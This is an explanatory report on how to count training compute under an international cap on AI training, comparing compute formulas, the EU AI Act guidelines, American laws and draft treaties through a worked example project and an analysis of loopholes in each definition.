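# How to count training compute under an international cap on AI training

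## What a cap on training compute limits

A cap on training compute is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several proposed international agreements on AI rely on such a cap. Large-scale training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and governments are more likely to succeed at finding and monitoring those chips than at predicting what a new model will be able to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only with approval and monitoring. The 10^24 limit is a convenient example, since the difficulties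 of counting are much the same at any level.

Those difficulties begin with the word "training", which covers more activities today than it did a few years ago.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used in a fixed pattern of calculations. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the model's outputs.

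In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training is all later training of the same weights. In fine-tuning, the developer repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task (called rollouts), a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a short program that checks a sum or another large model that needs its own chips. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, lists a separate block of 32 chips used only to score outputs throughout each reinforcement-learning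 stage.

Developers also train models on the outputs of other models. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", usually a larger model. A teacher can also generate synthetic data, which is ordinary text that the developer adds to the training set. The research group Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25 per cent of that model's pre-training budget, an unusually high share.

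Inference means running a trained model without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training a new model also involves inference, such as when the model generates rollouts, a grader model evaluates them, or a teacher model writes synthetic data. A rule that covers "training" and exempts "inference" therefore leaves unclear whether to count a large amount of computation that is both.

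### Operations, and two ways to estimate them

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take about 5,300 such chips a week, or a hundred of them a year. In practice, chips run well below their peak rate, so the same work would take more chips or more time.

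Two short formulas make it possible to estimate the work without watching any chip. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplication by its parameters. As a token passes through the model, the computer multiplies an incoming value by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived in this way at a cost of about 2P operations per token for a model with P parameters. Over D tokens, whether the model reads them or generates them:

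Compute for inference ≈ 2 × P × D

Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. Every layer of the model now needs two multiplications as large as the one in the forward pass. One carries the error back to the layer before, and the other finds the correction for the layer's own parameters. The backward pass therefore costs 4P per token, and the two passes together cost 6P:

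Compute for training ≈ 6 × P × D

Both formulas are still in use. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) repeats the derivation, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the second as its standard measure of a training budget. Both formulas leave out attention, the part of the calculation in which the model compares each token with the others in the passage. This part grows with the length of the text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested how much the omission matters in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, using Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of 6 or 7 per cent. They warn that the formula would need refining if developers began training mostly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens. P also has to count only the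 parameters active for a given token, because some models send each token through only part of the network.

A cap limits total training compute but lets the developer choose whether to use it on a larger model or on more text, as the training formula shows. Under the Chinchilla rule, a widely used rule of thumb from 2022, the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a cap of 10^24 operations, that means roughly 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers often choose a smaller model and far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run once it has users.

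### Compute as a proxy for capability

A cap on training compute limits the amount of arithmetic used to train a system, as a proxy for what the trained system can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit that directly, but that no one can confidently predict it before training.

The evidence for the proxy comes from scaling laws, which are regularities in how prediction error, or loss, falls as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss declined as a power of the compute used, over more than six orders of magnitude. The exponent is about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in efficiently used compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Lower loss has tended to go with better performance on practical tasks.

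Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute as a regulatory measure. A developer can estimate it from the plan before training begins and knows it before release. An outsider such as a cloud provider could check it without seeing the training data or the model's design. Evading a limit is hard because, with the same methods, less compute produces a weaker model. Cost also rises with compute, so a high limit leaves small organisations unregulated. They estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and those for 10^25 about $7 million. This advantage shrinks as the limit falls. At the same rate, a run of 10^24 costs less than $1 million, which many companies and some universities can afford.

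Outside checks also depend on finding the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of enforcement measures across eight proposed agreements, reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) but might miss smaller ones. A site of that size running at its peak rate would perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours.

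Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Some abilities appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself.

The case against a cap on training compute has become stronger, partly because a fixed cap limits capability less as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that pace, a model trained at the cap two years into a treaty would be as capable as one trained with nine times as much compute on the day the treaty was signed. Their draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the erosion of a cap by better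 methods as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when European legislators drafted their AI Act, so a single total was a fair summary. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has changed that. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent. It estimates that the added training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The comparison is only suggestive, because Epoch AI is guessing that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further. It argues that systems now gain so much from long reasoning and repeated attempts after release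 that the claim "training compute determines capability" is false at the frontier, and it proposes keeping training compute only as a first screen.

A cap can work even if compute does not determine a model's capability, as long as no one can exceed a given level of capability with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper range of test performance that models with a given amount of compute reach after post-training. That upper range rose consistently with compute, while the scores of models that had only been pre-trained often did not follow the pattern. Compute therefore predicts the best result obtainable from a given amount of it better than it predicts the result of any particular model, and a cap is meant to limit the best result. The upper limit still rises as methods improve, and test scores measure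 only part of capability.

The ceiling also holds only if the count includes the compute that produced the capability. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early language model distilled from a larger "teacher" model, kept 97 per cent of the teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. An inspector who counted only the compute used to train DistilBERT itself would have badly misjudged its capability.

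### Why loose wording costs more under a cap

A cap on training compute forbids training above a set number of operations, while a compute threshold triggers duties. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds, and may then sell it. Writers often use "threshold" for both. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 is a cap, and the "Monitored Threshold" of 10^22 is a threshold in the ordinary sense.

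Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should carry less burdensome and less final requirements. They would use compute to pick out models for closer study and base most decisions about safety measures on tests of the models' capabilities. A cap goes against this advice because it attaches the most final requirement of all to a crude measure. Scher and colleagues reply that tests come too late, because once a dangerous system exists, a treaty has to control its use as well as its training, which would take far more intrusive measures. Which side is right depends largely on whether a model can become dangerous before anyone has had the chance to test it.

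Precision matters much more under a cap than under a threshold, where rough counting is good enough. Heim and Koessler consider the exact method of measurement "not critical" for a threshold, because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. Erben and colleagues would exempt operations that make up less than 20 per cent of the total from detailed tracking, and they accept an error that turns a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP into 4 × 10^25. Mistakes around a threshold are also fairly easy to repair. The developer of a harmless model above it has to do some extra paperwork, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

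A developer under a cap will plan its largest run to end just short of the limit. If the agreement leaves out some kind of computation, the developer can use any amount of it and so has a reason to move work there. Each kind of computation that the agreement does count makes some model illegal. Two governments that read the same clause differently can each sincerely accuse the other of a breach. Amending the agreement later may not help, because the weights of a finished model are easy to copy.

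### An example project, item by item

Suppose a developer in a country bound by a cap of 10^24 FLOP makes a model with 50 billion parameters. It pre-trains the model on 3 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter, which is three times the Chinchilla ratio, because it expects many users. A teacher model with 200 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps a quarter of them as part of the pre-training text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 500 billion tokens of rollouts, a grader of the same size processes them all, and the developer trains the model on 100 billion of them.

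| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 50 billion × 3 trillion | 9.0 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 6 × 50 billion × 100 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| Rollouts | 2 × 50 billion × 500 billion | 5 × 10^22 |
| Grader passes | 2 × 50 billion × 500 billion | 5 × 10^22 |
| Synthetic data from the teacher | 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| Abandoned branches | assumed | 2.0 × 10^23 |
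| Recomputation to save memory | 2 × 50 billion × 3 trillion | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| The teacher's own training | 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Abandoned branches are versions of the model that the developer trained for a while and then dropped. Recomputation means discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. This saves a great deal of memory but requires a second forward pass over the whole training set.

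If only the operations that update the model's weights count, the project comes to 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP and is legal. If everything in the table counts, the same project comes to about 1.39 × 10^25 FLOP, almost fourteen times the cap. Even under the narrow definition, the project is only 7 × 10^22 FLOP below the cap, and a correction for attention as large as the one for Llama 3.1 would use up nearly all of that margin. Counting any one of synthetic data, abandoned branches or recomputation would put the project over the cap. Training the teacher alone took twelve times the compute the cap allows, so the teacher must either predate the treaty or come from a country that never joined.

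## How existing laws and draft treaties define training compute

Anyone drafting a cap can borrow a definition of training compute from existing law, but those laws mostly use training compute to decide who must file reports. Only the draft treaties use it to forbid training. The European Union has the most detailed text, spread across an article of the AI Act, a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) and guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

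### The EU's AI Act

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A model with these capabilities is classified as having "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its provider (the Act's term for whoever puts a model on the market under their own name).

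The article does not define "cumulative" or "training". Recital 111 partly fills the gap by extending the count to any activity or method meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". Its examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the production of synthetic data. Because this test is based on purpose, it also covers techniques invented after the recital was written. Reinforcement learning is not among the examples but easily meets the test. The phrase "prior to deployment" leaves unclear whether training after a model's release counts.

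In practice, a provider has to estimate the total before the main pre-training run, because that is when it reserves the chips. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it calculated the figure. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking its compute use for as long as the model exists. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model is, exceptionally, not dangerous enough to belong in the class. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

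### Two definitions in the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) detail how to count training compute under the EU AI Act. They do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Sources give different dates for the European Commission's guidelines, so it is not entirely clear whether the July 2025 text is current. That text was a draft that the Commission would formally adopt once it had translations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A law firm's newsletter, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but describes the 2025 content. The Commission's download page,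 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), has the text in all 24 EU languages under its original date. The 2026 dates are probably a mistake, or one of them may be the date of formal adoption.

Paragraph 118 gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or when determining whether a model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model, which includes far more.

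The narrow meaning applies to a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission treats a model above that threshold as general-purpose if it can also generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. It based the figure on eight models with roughly a billion parameters each, whose training compute it estimated at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One of these models was trained on 61 billion tokens, 164 times over, and the Commission counted all 10 trillion tokens processed. A treaty would also need a rule on whether to count repeated tokens.

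Under the narrow meaning, the example project's total is the 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP calculated earlier, provided that "directly" excludes the rollouts. A lawyer could argue that generating a rollout contributes directly to the update the developer computes from it, which would make the total 9.8 × 10^23. Both figures are well above 10^23, so the paperwork for the Commission is the same either way.

### What the cumulative count includes

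The European Commission does not give a complete list of what counts toward cumulative training compute because, it says, methods change too fast. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and it explicitly includes two kinds of compute.

If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. In the example project, the teacher model generated a trillion tokens and the developer kept a quarter of them, so the developer must count the full 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, not just the 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP for the tokens it kept.

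If a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, it must add the compute used to produce those weights to its own count. A company that continues training somebody else's open-weight model therefore starts its count at that model's total.

The Commission then lists compute that providers may leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data;
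- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- work that improves the model only through what people learned from it, such as exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data;
- the training of parent models used in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score rollouts;
- the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory.

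The list covers training a reward model but not running one. Under the general rule, a developer should probably count the grader's passes over the rollouts, since the scores steer the training. With that reading, the example project looks like this:

| Item | Treatment under the cumulative definition | FLOP counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | 9.0 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | Included | 3 × 10^22 |
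| Rollouts | Included, as privately generated training data | 5 × 10^22 |
| Grader passes | Not mentioned; included under the general rule | 5 × 10^22 |
| Synthetic data from the teacher | Included in full if private | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| Abandoned branches | Left out if only people learned from them | 0 |
| Recomputation | Left out | 0 |
| The teacher's own training | Left out | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.43 × 10^24** |

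The total is about 50% larger than the narrow figure. Both are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only the narrow figure is below a cap of 10^24, so whether the project is legal under that cap depends on which figure is used.

The developer could also easily lower the total to 1.03 × 10^24 by publishing the trillion tokens of synthetic data. The exemption depends only on whether the data is publicly accessible, so it would apply even if the developer generated the data itself and released it the day before training began. If the developer then persuaded the inspector that running a grader should be classed with training one, the total would fall to 9.8 × 10^23 and the project would be legal, even though the computation performed would be the same.

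### Distilled models

In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the Commission names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It responds by defining "model" broadly, so that everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run, before or after release, is part of that same model's lifecycle. This paragraph is probably the source of the mistaken belief that a distilled model's compute includes the original's.

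The annex on counting has the opposite rule. Compute used to train the parent model in distillation "need not be included", whether or not the parent is regarded as the same model as the distilled one. The two passages are compatible if paragraph 23 governs a provider's continuing duties and the annex governs how compute is counted. A company that distils its own systemic-risk model may have to meet the large model's duties for the small version too, because the Commission regards both as one model. An outsider who distils the same model does not add the parent's training compute to its own total, but must count the compute the parent used to generate private training data.

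For the example project, the exclusion removes the largest item, the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a model cheaply on a teacher's outputs and never accounts for the teacher. The paper finds the loophole in recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, and argues that some of the Commission's exclusions could open loopholes too. The Commission's 2025 guidelines have the same gap for parent models. The Commission can tolerate the gap because it can designate models below the threshold, a power that a numerical cap alone does not provide.

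### Modified models and the one-third rule

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider with duties of its own if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number of operations would have covered light changes to large models and missed heavy changes to small ones.

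Sometimes the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. The guidelines then substitute a third of the relevant legal line:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk (a third of 10^25);
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not (a third of 10^23).

A company that fine-tuned the example model would become a provider after using 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP if it knew the original total, and after a ninth of that if it did not. The fallback is normally stricter because a model usually has to be above the compute threshold before the rule applies to it. Modifiers therefore gain nothing by not knowing the original total, and a developer that publishes it lets its customers use the higher limit. A treaty could usefully include a stricter fallback of this kind.

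Anyone who crosses the line by modifying an ordinary model becomes the provider of the modified version, but has to document only their own changes and the data they used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances, and according to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the line.

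The one-third rule determines who should do the paperwork, and using it as a limit on training would be a serious mistake. Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could train it with a further 1.2 × 10^25 before having to file anything. That addition is twelve times the example cap, and the model was already far above the cap. If each company in a chain treats the model it receives as the original and stays just under a third, every step multiplies the total by about four-thirds. After eight steps the total is about ten times the original compute, and no company in the chain has become a provider.

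### American laws

American legislators have mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure and a hundred times the example cap. Their definitions are much shorter.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

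The statute improves on Recital 111 by naming reinforcement learning. It also includes integer operations, so a developer can't escape the count by changing the number format. It is less clear about what "reinforcement learning" covers. If California's wording governed a cap of 10^24, the example project would come to 9.3 × 10^23 counting only the weight updates, 9.8 × 10^23 with the rollouts added, and 1.03 × 10^24 with the grader added as well. All three readings are fair, but the project would be illegal under the third. The statute also sets no numerical threshold for "material", so a developer could claim that each change in a long series of small ones is immaterial.

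California also defines a frontier model separately from a frontier developer. A model's compute includes the original training run, whoever carried it out, while a developer's status depends on the compute that person has used or intends to use. A start-up that fine-tunes a giant model can therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. This is sensible in a reporting law because it spares the start-up a burden that the original developer already carries. In a prohibition, the same approach could allow a model to exceed the cap without anyone being in breach.

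Under the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The bill also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the amended text is the one to cite for the act in force. The June wording is still useful as a drafting idea. It covers a student model because it was distilled from a frontier model, whatever the student's own total, and so avoids the awkward question of how much of the teacher's compute to count toward that total.

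New York's cost condition would work badly in an international cap. Heim and Koessler estimate $70 million in chips for 10^26 operations, so even a run just over New York's compute threshold might have fallen below its cost threshold. Adding a $100 million condition to the example cap would exempt every run near the cap.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers but did not define training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how developers could evade such thresholds by fine-tuning, by reusing an existing model (which includes distillation), by enlarging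 one, or by shifting work to inference.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined covered models by a threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. It set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuned versions of those models. This was an early attempt to set a threshold for modifications, and unlike the EU's fraction, it did not vary with the size of the original model. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

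### Draft treaties

Draft treaties use much lower figures because they are meant to stop training before it becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They deliberately set their limits low and would let the parties change them later. They estimate that two well-known open-weight models are already above their Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, with DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

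The draft treaty defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, such as pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its Strict and Monitored Thresholds apply to training runs in general. It also limits any post-training run, meaning one carried out after a model's pre-training, to 10^23 FLOP. A separate rule covers number formats.

The draft's limit on post-training can apply to much smaller modifications than the EU's one-third rule. Under the draft, a developer could add no more than 10^23 FLOP to DeepSeek-R1 in a single run, or 2.5 per cent of the model's estimated total training compute. Under the EU rule, a developer could add thirteen times as much before becoming a provider.

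The definition is less clear about the activities that surround the updates. In the example project, pre-training uses 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP and stays below the main limit. Reinforcement learning uses 3 × 10^22 FLOP for the updates alone, 8 × 10^22 with the rollouts included, and 1.3 × 10^23 with the grader also included. The project therefore breaks the post-training limit only if the grader is part of a process that "optimises parameters". It arguably is, since the optimisation cannot run without scores, but the grader's own parameters never change, so its work could also be classed as ordinary inference. The teacher's synthetic data is even harder to fit under the definition, because the teacher may have generated it months before any optimisation began.

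The same boundary matters to inspectors, because the monitoring Scher and colleagues propose would begin by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. A cluster that generates rollouts or synthetic data would appear to be just running an existing model, even though its output is used for training.

The main provision of an earlier draft, Miotti and Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. "Developing" is broader than "training" and could cover the failed experiments and abandoned branches that the Commission leaves out. Counting these would add at least 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP to the example project's total. The ban also applies to a "system", which usually means one or more models together with the software around them,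 so several models in one product might share a single allowance.

### Where a reporting rule fails as a prohibition

Some of the difficulties come from the structure of the reporting laws, and a drafter who borrowed only their lists of what to include and exclude would still face them.

EU duties apply mainly to models that reach the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. The Commission partly addresses this by asking for notification before training ends, but an enormous model that a laboratory trained for its own research and never released would still be outside the law's main focus. Such a model would be central to a treaty that caps training. The cap has to apply during training, so it needs a rule for counting the compute used in an unfinished run.

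A treaty also has to define which models it covers. The European Commission gives examples of models that used 10^24 FLOP, exactly the example cap, but fall outside its rules because they can do only a narrow set of tasks. These models transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or simulate the weather, among other tasks. A treaty that forbade training "any AI model" above that figure would prohibit larger weather models, and few governments would sign it. If the treaty used the EU's test instead, inspectors would have to judge whether a model "displays significant generality", which they could hardly do before the model existed.

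The Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that reported 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^24 and still have reported honestly. A provider unsure whether it has crossed a notification threshold can notify anyway, but a developer unsure whether it has exceeded a cap has no equivalent option. One remedy would be to apply the cap to the top of the range. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer with a 30 per cent margin could then report at most 7.7 × 10^23, and would have a good reason to measure more carefully.

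The general rule that providers count whatever "contributed" to a model's capabilities works because one authority, the Commission, interprets it. The Commission can publish a new list when methods change, answer companies' questions, and defend its interpretation in one court. Parties to a treaty have no common interpreter unless they create one, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the example project because they disagree on whether to count the grader or the published data. A treaty could keep the general rule to cover new methods, but it would also need a closed list of the activities that developers use today and a body with the power to add to it.

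### The definitions compared

| Text | Figure and effect | Unit | Included | Excluded | Left silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(2) and Recital 111 | Above 10^25: presumed systemic risk, with duties to notify, test and reduce risk | Floating-point operations | Activities meant to enhance capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning | Nothing listed | Distillation, graders, abandoned work, training after deployment |
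| EU guidelines, narrow definition | Above 10^23: indicates a general-purpose model, if it also generates language, images or video | FLOP, all precisions equal | Compute directly contributing to parameter updates | Everything else, by implication | Whether rollouts contribute "directly" |
| EU guidelines, cumulative definition | Above 10^25: as under Article 51(2) | FLOP, all precisions equal | All compute that contributed to capabilities, including private synthetic data with discarded samples, and merged or inherited weights | Public synthetic data, evaluations, failed experiments, training of parent and reward models, recomputation | Running a grader; data published just before use |
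| EU guidelines, one-third rule | Modification above a third of the original's compute: the modifier becomes a provider. Fallbacks: 3.3 × 10^24 or 3.3 × 10^22 | FLOP | Compute used for the modification | The original's own compute, except as the yardstick | Chains of modifications by different companies |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26: publication and incident reports | Integer or floating-point operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Nothing listed | Synthetic data, distillation, graders, the meaning of "material" |
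| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (since amended) | Above 10^26 and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million: safety duties | Computational operations and dollars | Training; distilled models by descent | Cheaper runs, whatever their compute | Synthetic data, graders, abandoned work |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data: reports to the government | Integer or floating-point operations | "Training", undefined | Nothing listed | Nearly every borderline activity |
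| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 and $100 million; fine-tuned versions from 3 × 10^25 and $10 million: safety duties | Integer or floating-point operations and dollars | Training; fine-tuning of covered models | Cheaper runs, whatever their compute | Synthetic data, distillation, graders |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Above 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training: forbidden. From 10^22: approval and monitoring | FLOP, with a separate precision rule | Processes that optimise parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Nothing listed in the definition | Graders, synthetic data from a teacher |

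## Choosing what the cap applies to: a run, a model family, a developer or a year

The legal texts differ in what they add up as well as in which operations they include. The EU counts the compute behind a model, California has separate tests for models and developers, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits each training run. A cap of 10^24 FLOP has a different effect in each case, because a developer can do many runs in a year, build one model in several runs, or continue a run into the next year.

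The best unit depends on the aim of the treaty. Governments that fear a single very capable model need to limit the compute behind any one model. Such a cap does little to slow AI development as a whole, since better data and algorithms would keep progress going, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. To slow it, governments need to limit total compute, including what developers use for experiments to learn how to train better models.

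### Four units

A run is one training process from start to finish. A per-run cap needs few records: the model's size, the number of tokens, and logs from the chips used, which are often at a single site. Inspectors can compare these records with the developer's plan during training and stop the run before it reaches the limit. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for limiting single events. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons.

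A per-run cap limits the total compute used to train a model only if the model is trained in one run. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then trains it further in two separate runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. All three runs are legal under the draft treaty, because the first is below 10^24 and the others are below the separate post-training limit of 10^23. But the finished model has been trained with 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. A treaty can close this gap by counting split runs as one or by applying the cap to something other than a run. A per-run cap also allows any number of unrelated runs.

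A lineage is a model and all the earlier models its weights descend from. A lineage cap limits their combined training compute, so the last of the three runs would breach it. This is the best unit for limiting the strongest single model, but it needs the longest records. Weights pass from one company to another, and each new owner would need a reliable total for all earlier training compute. Scher and colleagues had confident compute estimates for only some of the notable models they charted, because public data was lacking.

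According to the draft's commentary, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A strict lineage cap would also forbid anyone to train these older models further. The draft instead treats any new training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, with its own limit of 10^23 FLOP per run.

A model's lineage total leaves out other models built from the same base. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then makes ten variants, each with 5 × 10^22 FLOP of further training. Each variant has a lineage total of 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and is within the cap. A model family includes the base and all its variants, so its total is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting by family captures more of the developer's training compute, but a large total doesn't mean that any one model in the family is especially capable.

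A developer total adds up the compute for everything one organisation trains. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on advanced AI should cover large companies rather than particular models. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, so a threshold on each model's compute can miss capable systems. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Their sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

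That trigger deliberately exempts small companies, which a cap cannot do. At Heim and Koessler's rates, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs less than $1 million, which is a thousandth of the trigger. A developer-level cap would therefore have to apply to everyone who trains models, and it would need records for every chip they own or rent.

The fourth unit is the calendar period. A cap on a developer's total compute needs one, because the total would otherwise only grow until the developer had to stop training for good. A treaty can also cap the compute used in each period by a country, a data centre or a group of chips. Such a cap requires dated logs of what the chips did, and it limits the pace of work but not the size of a model whose developer is willing to wait.

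A limit on the combined speed of a group of chips has much the same effect as a limit on compute per period. The draft treaty allows a group of chips to stay outside monitored sites if it is no faster than 16 Nvidia H100s combined. A group at that limit would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year of running at its peak rate, so it would need about two years to reach the cap.

### Four models in one year

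Suppose a developer trains four models in a year, each with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and none descends from another. Each model stays under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, whether the cap applies per run or per lineage, but the developer uses 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total that year.

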